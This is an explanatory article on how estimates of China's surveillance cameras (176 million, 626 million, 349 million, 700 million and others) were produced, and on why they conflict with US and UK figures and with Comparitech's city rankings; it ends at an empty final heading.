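# Estimates of the number of surveillance cameras in China

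## 2014 to 2017: the first counts and how they were made

China has more video surveillance cameras than any other country, but nobody has published a census of them. Commonly cited totals range from roughly 500 million to 700 million. Most come from forecasts that the market research firm IHS Markit made in 2017 and 2019, or from the website Comparitech, which reused those forecasts. IHS Markit's camera analysts moved to Informa Tech in 2019 and now publish under the name Omdia.

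The analysts estimated how many cameras manufacturers sold each year and how long a camera lasts, then used these estimates, rather than a direct count, to work out how many should still be running. This gives an estimate of the installed base, meaning the cameras in working use at a given date. It combines public cameras, run by government bodies such as the police, a city or a transport authority, with private cameras, which belong to shops, firms, landlords or households. The police may or may not be able to see what a private camera records.

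Counting private cameras together with city-owned ones affects any comparison between places. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* reports about 400 city-owned cameras in the American city of St. Louis, or 2.5 per square kilometre. Adding the roughly 200 private feeds that run to police headquarters raises the density by half, to 3.75.

Most accounts of the Chinese figures mention two government programmes, Skynet and Sharp Eyes. Skynet, which grew out of the Safe Cities campaign that the Ministry of Public Security began in 2003, put networked cameras on main roads and in crowded places, schools and business districts. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* dates Skynet to 2005, while Chinese state media date it to 2011. Sharp Eyes (Xueliang in Chinese) began in 2015 and extends video surveillance to rural areas and all key public spaces, with the goal of full coverage by 2020. The model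 was Pingyi, a county that had put up more than 28,500 cameras by 2016, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Residents there could watch the footage at home through a television box and press a button to summon the police. IHS Markit's *Top Video Surveillance Trends For 2018* described the main task of Sharp Eyes as connecting cameras in districts, towns and villages, including commercial ones, to a central platform. A shop's existing camera can therefore join a police network without changing the total number of cameras.

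### How IHS estimated the installed base

IHS, which became IHS Markit after a merger in 2016, published its first estimate of the world's installed base of surveillance cameras in 2015. It based the estimate on its records of how many cameras manufacturers shipped each year, which it had kept since 2004 and sorted by region and type of customer. A later edition, IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019), distinguishes 17 types of customer and treats China as a separate region.

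For each region and type of customer the analysts then assumed a service life, the number of years a camera stays in use before its owner scraps or replaces it. Cameras younger than the service life count as working and older ones count as gone. The installed base is the sum of all shipments still within their service life:

$$B_t = \sum_{g} \sum_{k=0}^{L_g - 1} S_{g,\,t-k}$$

Here *B* is the installed base at the end of year *t*, *g* is one group of customers in one region, *S* is the number of cameras shipped to that group in a given year, and *L* is the service life of that group's cameras in years. This is the simplest form of the method. IHS described it only in words when it announced the result, and its analysts may have assumed that cameras were retired gradually instead of all at once.

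The result was 245 million professionally installed cameras operating worldwide in 2014. Asia had 65 percent of them, or about 160 million. Niall Jenkins, the research manager who announced the figure in *245 Million Video Surveillance Cameras Installed Globally In 2014*, expected Asia's share to reach 68 percent by 2016, mainly because of growing shipments in China, but gave no separate total for the country.

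Jenkins remarked that owners in China replace cameras sooner than owners elsewhere. Cameras and the labour to fit them cost less there, so replacing a faulty one is cheap. Buyers in Europe and North America pay more and look for reliability. A million cameras sold in China therefore add less to the installed base over time than a million sold in Germany. An analyst who applied a European service life to Chinese sales would greatly overestimate the number installed.

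An example with round assumptions roughly illustrates the size of the overcount. If makers ship 181 million cameras worldwide every year and China takes about 75 percent of them, or 136 million, the number installed in China is 136 million times the service life in years.

| Assumed service life | Installed base in China (illustration) |
|---|---|
| 3 years | about 408 million |
| 5 years | about 680 million |
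| 7 years | about 950 million |

Every row uses the same sales figures, so the spread of more than half a billion cameras comes entirely from differing assumptions about when people throw cameras away.

Real stocks would be lower than the table shows because earlier shipments were smaller. IHS Markit's white paper *Video surveillance* reports that shipments in China grew by 29.6 percent in 2013, 38.5 percent in 2014 and 34.6 percent in 2015, but by only 2.3 percent in 2016. At those growth rates, five years of shipments total about 3.6 times the latest year's, which would reduce the table's 680 million to about 490 million.

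### What the inputs cover

Both inputs to the illustration come from IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, and both are uncertain. IPVM reported that IHS forecast sales of 181 million surveillance cameras in 2019, but didn't specify whether that included home cameras, which it may well have. IHS Markit had forecast a little over 130 million professional cameras for 2018, and a wider definition or a revised series seems more likely than growth to explain a rise of more than a third in one year.

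If the total includes home cameras, China's share of it must be lower. IHS Markit tracks consumer cameras as a separate market. *Consumer Video Surveillance Market to Top $1 Billion in 2018* (Security Today, 2018) reports that the United States alone took about 48 percent of standalone networked consumer cameras in 2017, so China cannot have taken 75 percent of them.

The 75 percent is IPVM's own guess. IPVM's *What Percentage Of Security Cameras Are Manufactured In China* bases it on IHS's revenue figures, which show China as by far the largest market by value. IPVM reasons that because cameras are cheaper there, China's share of units must be larger than its share of revenue. This is sound, but it doesn't establish a share as high as 75 percent. IHS Markit forecast China's share of world revenue at about 46 percent for 2018. For that revenue to buy 75 percent of the cameras, the average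 price in China would have to be under 30 percent of the price elsewhere. IHS Markit's analysts did call network cameras much cheaper in China, but it is unclear whether they were that much cheaper. The revenue also includes recorders and other equipment, which makes the calculation less reliable.

The installed base is more clearly defined. Jenkins counted professionally installed cameras, and IHS Markit did the same in its later world forecast, according to Biometric Update's *Global sales of video surveillance equipment projected to surpass 20 billion*. "Professional" refers to how a camera is sold and fitted, not who owns it, so the count includes a camera that a security firm fits in a noodle shop but excludes one that a family buys online and puts on a shelf.

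IPVM has doubted for years that outsiders can check such counts. When a reader asked for unit sales, IPVM's *Number Of Video Cameras Sold + Hikvision Manufactured Number* compared IHS's forecast of 98 million cameras for 2017 with a claim in a promotional video by Hikvision, the largest Chinese manufacturer, that it made over 260,000 cameras a day. That rate would come to 95 million a year, nearly the whole world market. Hikvision then explained that 260,000 was its daily capacity and that it had made more than 55 million cameras in 2016, or about 151,000 a day.

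Even the corrected figure is hard to reconcile with IHS Markit's estimates. It is more than half of the 106.4 million professional cameras that the firm counted worldwide that year, but the firm put Hikvision's share of the world market at only about a fifth. Low prices, home cameras and cameras made for other brands could explain the gap, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it each accounts for. IPVM declined to guess at true production.

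The 98 million was also only part of the total, though a specialist publication had treated it as the whole. IHS Markit's *Top Video Surveillance Trends for 2017* gives it as the forecast for network cameras and adds 29 million HD CCTV cameras, which send high-definition pictures over older coaxial cable. When asked in March 2019 for a breakdown by country, John Honovich of IPVM replied that such figures are at best "educated guesses about what cameras are sold where" (IPVM's *Camera Install Base By Country/ Continent Report* (2019)).

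### 176 million, 626 million and 20 million

The first widely quoted total for China appeared in June 2017, in a Wall Street Journal article on facial recognition by Josh Chin and Liza Lin. Madan's *China’s State Is Reading Its Citizens’ Faces* reprints the article, which cited an IHS Markit estimate that China had 176 million surveillance cameras "in public and private hands" and would install about 450 million new ones by 2020. Later that year, Frank Hersey of the technology site TechNode dated the 176 million to 2016 and gave IHS Markit's forecast as a total of 626 million cameras by 2020.

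IHS Markit's shipment figures allow a rough check on the 176 million. If China took 75 percent of the 106.4 million professional cameras shipped in 2016, and its earlier shipments followed the growth rates above, it received about 158 million in 2015 and 2016 alone. A stock of 176 million would then mean that cameras lasted little more than two years. If China took half, they would have lasted about four years, which seems more natural for a camera, even a cheap one. This is a reason to suspect that 75 percent is too high, but 176 million is believable with either share.

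The 626 million figure is much harder to believe. It is exactly 176 million plus 450 million, so it treats every new camera as an addition to the stock. That works only if nobody in China removes an old camera between 2016 and 2020. But Jenkins had singled out the Chinese market for quick replacement, and the firm's own white paper expected future demand there to be "increasingly for replacements rather than new installations".

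The shipment forecasts also suggest that 450 million new cameras was a reasonable, if generous, forecast of China's gross sales, but not of its net growth. IHS Markit expected shipments worldwide of about 127 million cameras in 2017, over 130 million in 2018 and 181 million in 2019. If China bought three quarters of these, it would have bought about 330 million, and a further 120 million in 2020 would bring the total to 450 million. But with a service life of four years or less, every camera in place in 2016 would be gone by the end of 2020. To replace them and still add 450 million, China would have had to buy 626 million cameras in four years, nearly 300 million of them in 2020 alone.

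The 626 million figure most likely came from someone adding a sales forecast to the number of cameras already installed. Hersey's wording suggests that IHS Markit may have done this itself. In 2019 the firm revised its figures to 349 million cameras for 2018 and 567 million for 2021, well below the growth implied by the earlier figure. However, people kept using 626 million, and Comparitech later adopted it.

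Chinese state television gave a very different number in September 2017, when the fifth episode of the documentary series *Brilliant China* presented Skynet as the world's largest video surveillance network, with more than 20 million cameras. The military researcher Wang Qiang quoted the narration that month in a comment for Global Times, arguing that protecting privacy was part of Skynet's purpose (Wang (2017), in *保护隐私是“天网工程”题中之意*). Radio Free Asia's *China Uses Artificial Intelligence to Monitor Pedestrians, Vehicles* took the figure from the same documentary and described the cameras as being in public places. ChinaFile attributes the 20 million cameras to 16 provinces and cities, which would mean that the figure excludes part of the country.

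CGTN, the state broadcaster's English channel, went further. Its *2017 World's Eye on China* described the 20 million as "AI-equipped cameras", installed since 2011 and able to detect a person's age, gender and the colour of their clothes. That cannot be true of the cameras themselves, because according to IHS Markit nobody installed surveillance equipment based on deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, until 2016.

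Older cameras can still send images to software on a server, so a facial-recognition camera is best defined as one whose images are matched against a database of faces, either on the camera or on a server. Chin and Lin noted that nobody knew how many Chinese cameras fitted that description, and that any high-definition camera potentially could.

The 20 million and 176 million figures do not contradict each other. The first is the official figure for Skynet, a police programme, and the second is IHS Markit's sales-based estimate of all professionally installed cameras. Skynet accounts for about a ninth of that total, but the rest were not all private. South China Morning Post's *China the most surveilled nation*, which correctly distinguishes the two figures, reports that local authorities ran their own systems in places including kindergartens, restaurant kitchens and taxis. Neither figure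 shows how many cameras the Chinese state ran altogether in 2017.

Much of the press did not distinguish between them. Within days of the Wall Street Journal article, Techdirt's *China's Surveillance Plans Include 600 Million CCTV Cameras Nationwide* (2017) had added 176 million and 450 million and rounded the total. The text attributed the figures to industry research and acknowledged that they were uncertain, but the headline presented a market forecast that included private cameras as a government plan.

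In December 2017 the BBC published a video in which its reporter John Sudworth tested the police system in the city of Guiyang. The video's description, quoted in Popular Sociology's *Mass Surveillance in China*, begins with China's claim to be building "the world's biggest camera surveillance network", followed immediately by figures of 170 million cameras in place and an estimated 400 million more within three years. State television had made the same claim about Skynet's 20 million cameras. The 170 million and 400 million figures look like IHS Markit's, rounded down.

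Asia Times credited the 170 million to China Central Television, which had given a figure of 20 million, and added the BBC's 400 million to reach 570 million. Dividing the population by that total gave 2.28 people per camera. In under three months, the reported size of the police network had risen from 20 million cameras to 170 million, and it was expected to reach 570 million. The 56 million difference between that total and Hersey's 626 million was due entirely to rounding.

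Police closed in on BBC reporter Sudworth after seven minutes. Asia Times reported that at least three cameras had recognised the reporter on a footbridge. The Next Web's *Watch this BBC reporter try to evade China's massive CCTV network* described the task as staying hidden from more than 170 million cameras.

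## 2018 and 2019: the revised estimate and the comparison with the United States and Britain

In December 2019 IHS Markit announced new figures for China. According to its press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China’s*, China had 210 million cameras in 2015 and 349 million in 2018, and would have 567 million by 2021. For the United States the firm gave 47 million, 70 million and 85 million for the same years. The trade press, including SecurityWorldMarket in *US per citizen camera count rivals China* (2019), ran the release on 18 December, after the Wall Street Journal had published part of the data.

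The revision raised the estimates for past years and lowered the forecast for future ones. The old estimate was 176 million cameras in 2016, while the new one is 210 million in 2015. The new series grows by about 46 million a year between 2015 and 2018, which implies roughly 255 million cameras in 2016, about 45 percent more than the old estimate. The new figure for 2015 is also well above the roughly 160 million that the firm had estimated for all of Asia in 2014.

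The release does not explain the change, but the firm's shipment figures suggest that the analysts now assumed Chinese cameras last nearly twice as long, had raised their record of past sales, or both. If China took 75 percent of the professional cameras shipped worldwide, 349 million is almost exactly the number it received from 2015 to 2018, so cameras would last four years. If it took half, 349 million equals more than seven years of shipments. The same calculations for the old estimate of 176 million gave a little over two years at the 75 percent share and about four years at half. The new total also weakens the case against the 75 percent share, because a four-year life is easier to believe than a seven-year life in a market known for quick replacement.

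The old forecast of 626 million cameras by 2020 implied that China would add about 112 million a year. The new one implies 73 million a year from 2018 to 2021. At that rate, China would have about 494 million in 2020, some 130 million fewer than in the old forecast. The new forecast was still bold, since China would have to add cameras more than 1.5 times as fast as it had in the previous three years. The 2021 figures also go beyond the period IHS Markit advertised for the study, whose forecasts stop at 2020.

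The firm expected the number of cameras worldwide to rise from 770 million in 2019 to one billion in 2021, with just over half of them in China, according to Biometric Update's *Surveillance cameras to reach 1 billion by 2021*. CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China* said the total would reach one billion in 2025, which looks like a mistake.

### One camera for every four people

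News reports focused on the number of people per camera. IHS Markit estimated that in 2018 China had one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States one for every 4.6, followed by Taiwan (5.5), the United Kingdom (6.5) and Singapore (7.1). Oliver Philippou, who led the research, said that future debate over mass surveillance was "likely to concern America as much as China". CBS News wrote that the United States was nearly as bad as China, except that businesses were doing the watching.

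*The US, like China, has about one surveillance camera for every four* (2019), a report by the technology site The Verge, gave the forecasts for 2021 and added that China would "continue to have nearly the same ratio of cameras to citizens as the US". The forecasts contradict this claim. The table uses IHS Markit's published ratios for 2018 and, for the other years, rounded populations of 1.4 billion for China and 330 million for the United States.

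| Year | Cameras in China | Cameras in the US | People per camera, China | People per camera, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 210 million | 47 million | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 2018 | 349 million | 70 million | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2021 (forecast) | 567 million | 85 million | 2.5 | 3.9 |

China and the United States had nearly the same number of cameras per resident in 2015 and 2018, but IHS Markit expected China to have over 50% more per resident by 2021. It forecast that growth would speed up in China and slow in the United States from nearly 8 million new cameras a year to 5 million.

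A small change in the assumed lifespan of cameras, which outsiders cannot check, is enough to reverse even the 2018 ranking. China ranks ahead of the United States if it buys 75 percent of the world's cameras and keeps them for four years. If they lasted three years instead, the Chinese total would fall by about 78 million, leaving around 5.2 people per camera, and the United States would lead.

Home cameras, most of which IHS Markit leaves out, could also reverse the comparison. CBS News mentioned police partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, as part of American surveillance, but IHS Markit's figure of 70 million doesn't include doorbell cameras that owners install themselves. Since Americans buy so many of the world's home cameras, a count that included them would narrow the gap and might close it.

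The British ratio of 6.5 probably covers Ireland as well. The release mentions only the United Kingdom, but IHS Markit lists "UK and Eire" as a single region in its outline of the study, and some news reports gave the ratio for the UK and Ireland together. This isn't quite certain, because Singapore has a ratio but no region of its own in the outline, so the analysts could evidently split a region. The difference is small, since the ratio implies about 10 million cameras for the United Kingdom alone and 11 million for both countries.

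### Who owns the cameras

In 2018, city surveillance accounted for more of China's installed cameras than any other sector, while in the United States the largest share was in shops and commercial premises. IHS Markit attributed the Chinese pattern to government funding, above all from the Sharp Eyes programme.

City surveillance is the largest of the 17 types of customer, but the release does not give its share, which could in principle be as little as 6 or 7 percent of the total. The release therefore does not show that the police or city governments run most of the 349 million cameras.

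It does contain one comparison, that China's city surveillance base was "proportionally 4.5 times larger" than America's. The trade report *Both China and U.S. see rise in video surveillance cameras* dropped the word "proportionally", which turned this into a statement about absolute numbers. The totals show why that reading is almost certainly wrong. Let *c* be the share of Chinese cameras that belong to city surveillance and *u* the American share. If China had 4.5 times as many such cameras in absolute terms, then

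$$\frac{c}{u} = \frac{4.5 \times 70}{349} \approx 0.9$$

City surveillance would be a slightly smaller share of the total in China than in the United States. That is arithmetically possible, but it contradicts IHS Markit's contrast between a Chinese market led by cities and an American one led by shops.

"Proportionally" could mean relative to each country's total number of cameras or relative to its population. China had about 22 times as many city surveillance cameras as the United States under the first meaning and about 19 times as many under the second. If 5 percent of American cameras belonged to cities, a figure used here only for illustration, that would be 3.5 million, and China would have had somewhere around 70 million. Under either meaning, the ratio of about 20 to 1 is a far better measure of the difference in government surveillance than the comparison of 4.1 and 4.6 people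 per camera.

Sales figures from IDC, another market research firm, also point to a large government role. EMSNow's *IDC Releases China Video Surveillance Equipment Tracker Report* put spending on video surveillance equipment in China at $10.6 billion in 2018, excluding home systems, with government accounting for 47.6 percent. The South China Morning Post reported that transport accounted for a further 10.7 percent and education for 7.1 percent. Since the state runs most Chinese railways and schools, its total share was probably well over half.

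Its share of the cameras may be lower than its share of the spending. Cameras accounted for 64.3 percent of the spending, and the rest went on recorders, storage and software, which a city-wide network needs in larger amounts than a corner shop does. Police forces also tend to buy more expensive cameras. AI cameras made up 2.0 percent of spending, though IDC expected their sales to grow by 42 percent a year.

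### 200 million and 2.76 billion

At about the same time as the IHS Markit release, the computer security website PreciseSecurity published a ranking that put the United States first in cameras per person. It listed 200 million cameras in China and 50 million in the United States. Security Sales & Integration's *Top 10 Countries and Cities by Number of Surveillance Cameras* gives the results as 15.3 cameras per 100 people in the United States, 14.4 in China and 7.5 in the United Kingdom, or one camera for every 6.5, 6.9 and 13.3 people respectively.

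Both totals are suspiciously round, and they resemble IHS Markit's 2015 figures of 210 million cameras in China and 47 million in the United States. PreciseSecurity may have used older data, though this is a guess. The ranking depends on the rounding, because the Chinese figure was "at least" 200 million and China would match the United States per person at about 213 million.

The ranking has other faults. India's figure is the total for nine cities, Brazil's for ten, and Russia's for only Moscow and St. Petersburg. Japan is listed with 5 million cameras and 2.7 per 100 people, which cannot both be right for a country of about 126 million. Humza's *Report finds the US has the largest number of surveillance cameras* quotes the site's definition of CCTV as a television system whose signals "are not publicly distributed but are monitored", which leaves open whether home cameras count. IHS Markit's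 comparison also has problems, but the firm at least applied one method to every country.

Song's *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022* attributes a much stranger forecast to IDC and compares it with about 30 million cameras in the United States. Chinascope's *By 2022, Every Chinese Will "Own" Two Surveillance Cameras* dates IDC's report to 30 January 2019 and cites a story that Radio Free Asia's Chinese service ran five days later.

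The figure is impossible. Starting from 349 million cameras in 2018, China would have had to add 2.4 billion in four years, or about 600 million a year, even if none broke. That is more than three times the sales that IHS had forecast for the entire world in 2019. ABI Research's *Commercial Video Analytics Market Sizing and Expectations* put the installed base of surveillance cameras at about 765 million in 2022, which is little more than a quarter of what IDC supposedly expected in China alone. (It is also well below IHS Markit's billion for 2021, so the world total is itself in doubt.)

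IDC's own sales data also rule the number out. Spending on cameras in China was about $6.8 billion in 2018, and IDC expected it to grow by 13.9 percent a year. At that rate, spending from 2019 to 2022 would total roughly $38 billion, or $16 for each of the 2.4 billion extra cameras. Based on IHS Markit's shipment figures, average spending per camera in 2018 was between $70 and $105.

The 2.76 billion figure may come from a mistake in converting Chinese numbers. Chinese has a unit, *yi*, for 100 million, so 276 million is 2.76 *yi*, and anyone who read *yi* as "billion" would multiply the number by ten. But the Radio Free Asia story was in Chinese and, according to Chinascope's summary, already had two cameras for every person. If there was a mistake, it happened before the number reached the English-language press, perhaps inside IDC. It is also unclear whether 276 million was the original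 number, because it is lower than IHS Markit's total for 2018. It could be a forecast for public cameras alone, since Song described the number as the size of China's "public surveillance camera network". The mistake can't be confirmed without IDC's own wording, and the 2.76 billion figure should be dropped.

The figure of 30 million in Song's report is also open to question. Within a single year, readers could find estimates of 30, 50 and 70 million cameras in the United States, which range from 11 people per camera to fewer than 5.

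### How many cameras does Britain have?

Britain has no census of cameras either, but its researchers, police and security industry have been counting them for over twenty years and have usually explained their methods. Their results differ by a factor of more than ten.

The best-known figure, 4.2 million, goes back to two shopping streets in south-west London. McCahill and Norris (2002), in *CCTV in London*, surveyed 211 premises in Putney, on the High Street and the Upper Richmond Road, and found working cameras in 86 of them, or 41 percent. Sixty of these gave a number, and the average was 4.1 cameras. London had 251,000 businesses registered for value added tax, so the two criminologists multiplied:

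$$251{,}000 \times 0.41 \times 4.1 \approx 422{,}000$$

They rounded this up to 500,000 to allow for street systems, transport, hospitals and schools, and called the result a "guesstimate". London had 7.2 million people, so this meant one camera for every 14. Applying the same ratio to a national population of 60 million gave 4,285,000 cameras.

Each step is open to objection. About three quarters of the Putney premises were shops, restaurants, cafes and pubs, while nearly 37 percent of London's registered businesses were in finance, property and business services. This difference matters a great deal because every bank in the sample had cameras and none of the 18 estate agents did. Some registered businesses also have no premises. The last step assumes that a Welsh village has as many cameras per head as London. Rounding also affected the result, as an unrounded 14.4 people per camera would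 have produced 4.17 million.

In 2011 Graeme Gerrard, deputy chief constable of Cheshire, and Richard Thompson, who ran the force's mapping system, based their estimate on a whole county instead of the two streets. Community support officers visited businesses across Cheshire and recorded their cameras. According to Security Buyer, they found 9,766 private cameras with a view of public space. Gerrard and Thompson calculated separate densities for urban and rural areas and weighted them to match the country as a whole, which gave 2.805 cameras per 100 people, or 1.7 million nationally. Adding 33,433 cameras run by local authorities and 115,000 on public transport brought the total to 1.85 million.

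The estimate started from a real count but depended heavily on extrapolation. Cheshire had just over a million residents, so the officers had found slightly less than one private camera per 100 people. At that rate Britain would have had about 590,000 private cameras, roughly a third of the published number. Reweighting for towns explains some of the increase, but it can hardly explain a near tripling unless almost everyone in Cheshire lived in the countryside. The urban and rural densities may have been averaged across districts instead of residents.

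The 1.85 million estimate also covers fewer kinds of camera than the Putney figure. The *CCTV Workshop Summary Report* from BSI, Britain's national standards body, notes that the estimate leaves out cameras in private places, which "could boost numbers substantially". The Putney count includes cameras such as one over a till at the back of a shop, which the Cheshire count leaves out. Gerrard pointed out that anyone who says one country has more cameras than any other must know the number in every country, and this applies equally well to claims about China.

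The British Security Industry Association (BSIA), which represents companies that sell and install such systems, used a third method in 2013. Its researchers divided the economy into more than 200 sectors, such as schools and sewage works, and made a low, a medium and a high estimate for each. According to IFSEC Global, they based the estimates on the number of properties and their floor area, or on another measure where those didn't suit. Security Today's *Just how many CCTV cameras are there in the UK?* reports totals of 4 million, 4.9 million and 5.9 million cameras.

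The association used the result to argue that Britain was not a state-run "surveillance society". Caton (2014), in *Private CCTV systems outnumber government cameras 70 to 1*, estimated that there was about one publicly owned camera per 1,000 people, or about 64,000 in all. This roughly matches the 70,000 obtained by dividing the medium estimate by 70. Caton, who was the association's head of communications, also quoted the report's caveat that any figures, including its own, were "open to challenge".

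In 2022 the BSIA announced a much higher estimate of 21.1 million cameras, based on research by Anekanta Consulting. Moore (2022), in *BSIA's Bigger Picture report underlines growing use of video surveillance*, compares this with six million in 2013, the top of the earlier range. The new figure is more than four times the earlier medium estimate. Nearly all the growth was in the private sector. Counting video doorbells and other home cameras would explain much of the rise, but only members can read the full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes them.

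The newer figure has not replaced the others. The Scottish Government's *Public space CCTV* gives 7.3 million cameras for the United Kingdom, public and private combined, and lists the number of public-space cameras as "unknown".

| Estimate for the United Kingdom | Cameras | People per camera |
|---|---|---|
| McCahill and Norris, 2002 | 4.3 million | 14 |
| Gerrard and Thompson, 2011 | 1.85 million | 33 |
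| BSIA, 2013 | 4 to 5.9 million | 11 to 16 |
| IHS Markit, for 2018 | about 10 million | 6.5 |
| PreciseSecurity, 2019 | 5 million | 13 |
| Scottish Government | 7.3 million | 9 |
| BSIA, 2022 | 21.1 million | 3.2 |

Depending on which estimate in the table is used, Britain has either far fewer cameras per head than China had in 2018 or noticeably more. Comparing a British figure from one source with a Chinese figure from another is therefore almost useless, and national comparisons are usable only within a single series, such as IHS Markit's.

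Researchers in Britain can use freedom of information requests to count the cameras that public bodies own. For *Watching You, Funded by You*, Comparitech asked all 380 councils and 45 police forces how many cameras each ran. It also asked the councils how many of their cameras could recognise faces. Shops, offices and households have no duty to answer such requests. The BSIA estimated in 2013 that private cameras outnumbered those of the police and councils by as much as 70 to 1.

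## 2019 to 2026: Comparitech's rankings and the figure of 700 million

Comparitech, a British website that compares technology services, is best known in this field for its world rankings of cities. Its 2019 ranking, *The 20 most-surveilled cities in the world*, compared 120 cities by public cameras per 1,000 residents. Chongqing came first with 168, London sixth with 68 and Beijing ninth with 40. The researchers looked for a separate figure for each city on police websites and in government reports and news articles.

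Several of the Chinese figures are suspiciously precise, and five of them turn out to be rounder numbers multiplied repeatedly by 1.2.

| City | Cameras in the 2019 ranking | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Chongqing | 2,579,890 | 500,000 × 1.2⁹ |
| Shenzhen | 1,929,600 | 1,340,000 × 1.2² |
| Shanghai | 2,985,984 | 1,000,000 × 1.2⁶ |
| Tianjin | 1,244,160 | 600,000 × 1.2⁴ |
| Ji'nan | 540,463 | 181,000 × 1.2⁶ |

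This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Comparitech seems to have taken older reports and assumed that the number of cameras grew by 20 percent a year until 2019. The Shenzhen match is the strongest evidence, because Comparitech still cites a report of 1.34 million cameras there in 2017, exactly two years earlier. By the same calculation, the Chongqing figure would go back to a figure for 2010.

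These five cities took the top five places, in large part because of the assumed growth. With 500,000 cameras, Chongqing would have had 33 per 1,000 people, fewer than Beijing. Comparitech apparently did not adjust Beijing's round figure of 800,000.

A year later, Shanghai was back to exactly 1 million cameras and Beijing had risen to 1.15 million, according to the July 2020 figures reproduced in *10 of the World's Most CCTV-Monitored Cities* (Pusparisa, 2020). The 2021 edition, Bischoff's *Surveillance camera statistics*, kept both figures and ranked Taiyuan first. Chongqing was no longer in the top 20.

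| City | 2019 edition | 2021 edition | Current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 800,000 (40 per 1,000) | 1,150,000 (55) | 11,168,320 (494) |
| Shanghai | 2,985,984 (113) | 1,000,000 (36) | 15,065,778 (494) |
| Shenzhen | 1,929,600 (159) | 400,000 (32) | about 6.7 million (494) |
| London | 627,707 (68) | 691,000 (73) | over 130,000 (13) |

The changes in the table come mostly from Comparitech's choice of sources. Its estimate for Shenzhen fell by four fifths between 2019 and 2021 and then rose by more than six million, although cameras were not removed and installed on that scale.

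The 2021 edition also contained two very different camera densities for China. Bischoff repeated IHS Markit's estimate that the world had 770 million cameras, 54 percent of them in China. That is about 416 million, or roughly 297 for every 1,000 people. But the 16 Chinese cities in the top 20, the most heavily watched in the country, had only 5.9 million cameras for 136 million residents, or 44 per 1,000, about a seventh of the national average.

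Both figures could be right only if they counted different things. Comparitech's city figures mainly covered cameras used by government bodies, while IHS Markit's total also included those used by shops, offices and landlords. If the whole country had been as densely covered as those 16 cities, it would have had about 61 million public cameras. This calculation gives some idea of how much the definition matters, although the city figures were too old and incomplete to produce a good estimate.

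### One ratio for every Chinese city

In July 2022 Comparitech replaced separate figures for Chinese cities with a national range of 540 to 626 million cameras. Chinascope's *626 Million Surveillance Cameras Are All over China*, which summarises a Voice of America report, gives the corresponding densities as 372.8 and 432.2 cameras per 1,000 people.

Both ends of the range come from old IHS Markit forecasts, but for different years. The lower figure, 540 million, is 54 percent of the billion cameras that the firm expected worldwide by the end of 2021. The upper figure, 626 million, is its 2017 forecast for 2020, which it had since replaced. Chinascope nevertheless presented 626 million as the latest estimate and 540 million as too low. IHS Markit's forecast for China in 2021 was 567 million. The lower figure was 27 million short of that only because Comparitech used a rounded world total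 and China's share for 2019.

The current edition dates from June 2025, when SecurityInfoWatch's *Comparitech Report Highlights Rise in Global Surveillance, Spotlights U.S. Cities* (2025) covered it. Comparitech now starts from 700 million cameras and divides by a population of about 1.42 billion:

$$\frac{700 \text{ million}}{1{,}416 \text{ million}} \times 1{,}000 \approx 494.25$$

It then multiplies this ratio by each city's population. The figure of 11,168,320 cameras for Beijing is 22,596,500 people times 0.49425, and no cameras were counted there to produce it. The same method would give a village of 1,000 people in Tibet 494 cameras.

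Comparitech says it used the national ratio because estimates for Chinese cities were old and varied wildly. The 2019 figures support that description. Comparitech also says that it chooses the lower figure when sources disagree, but for China it chose one well above both 540 and 567 million.

Most of Beijing's rise from 40 to 494 cameras per 1,000 people comes from Comparitech's switch from city figures to a national ratio. Had Comparitech used a national ratio in 2019, its figure for Beijing would have been about 297, over seven times the one it published. Replacing 416 million with 700 million accounts for the remaining increase from 297 to 494, some of which may be real growth.

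London's fall from 68 to 13 is the same kind of change in reverse. The old figure of 627,707 must have included private cameras, because the British Security Industry Association's 2013 estimate implied only about 70,000 publicly owned cameras in the whole country. It is closer to McCahill and Norris's guess of 500,000 for London, which included private cameras. The current figure of just over 130,000 covers what Comparitech calls public surveillance cameras.

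Comparitech changed its Beijing count from mainly public cameras to all cameras, and its London count from all cameras to public ones, and then ranked the two cities in one list.

The effect is even clearer in the United States. The current edition gives Los Angeles 12.4 cameras per 1,000 people, about a fortieth of Beijing's density. IHS Markit's estimate for the United States in 2018 works out at roughly 217 per 1,000. If Comparitech applied that national average to American cities, as it applies China's to Beijing, Beijing's density would be a little over twice that of Los Angeles, and New York would have about 1.7 million cameras instead of 80,303.

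The same edition gives Tokyo only 1.35 cameras per 1,000 people, which is plausible for cameras run by public bodies but not for all the cameras in a city full of shops, offices and stations. The list is inconsistent even outside China. Lahore is fifth with 410,297 cameras, but 400,000 of these are private cameras that the authorities have mapped. Without them, Lahore would have 0.7 per 1,000 people, about half Tokyo's rate.

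Other publications can miss these differences when they reuse the list. Geographical presented its version as a ranking of public cameras, with "Cities of China" first at 373 per 1,000, but that figure includes private cameras. Voronoi handled the data better in a 2026 chart, leaving Chinese cities out of the ranking and noting that no figures for individual cities were available.

### The origin of 700 million

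Comparitech writes that IHS Markit expected about a billion cameras worldwide from 2021 onward and that 700 million of these are in China. IHS Markit did forecast the billion, but its figure for China was 567 million, not 700 million. That left 433 million cameras for the rest of the world, compared with 300 million under Comparitech's figure.

The earliest use of the 700 million figure found so far is in *Big Brother is watching*, a news article of 30 March 2023. Sharma (2023) wrote that China had "over 700 million surveillance cameras", or one for every two citizens, and gave no source. The article also credits IHS Markit with 567 million for 2021 and cites the security company TAL Global, but TAL Global's *China Camera Surveillance System* mentions only 20 million, 350 million and 567 million. No original estimate of 700 million has been found.

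Someone may have extended IHS Markit's forecast, which had China adding about 73 million cameras a year up to 2021. Two more years at that pace would give 713 million at the end of 2023.

It seems at least as likely that the ratio came before the total. In August 2019 Biometric Update's *London and Atlanta join Chinese cities* reported Comparitech's view that China might have one camera for every two people by the following year, or less than a third of that. The 2022 Voice of America report used almost the same ratio. Sharma put the population at 1.45 billion, and half of that is "over 700 million". If so, the figure is the 626 million forecast, rounded up to one camera for every two people and then converted back into a total. Confirming either explanation would require an earlier source.

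### Why Skynet cannot have 700 million cameras

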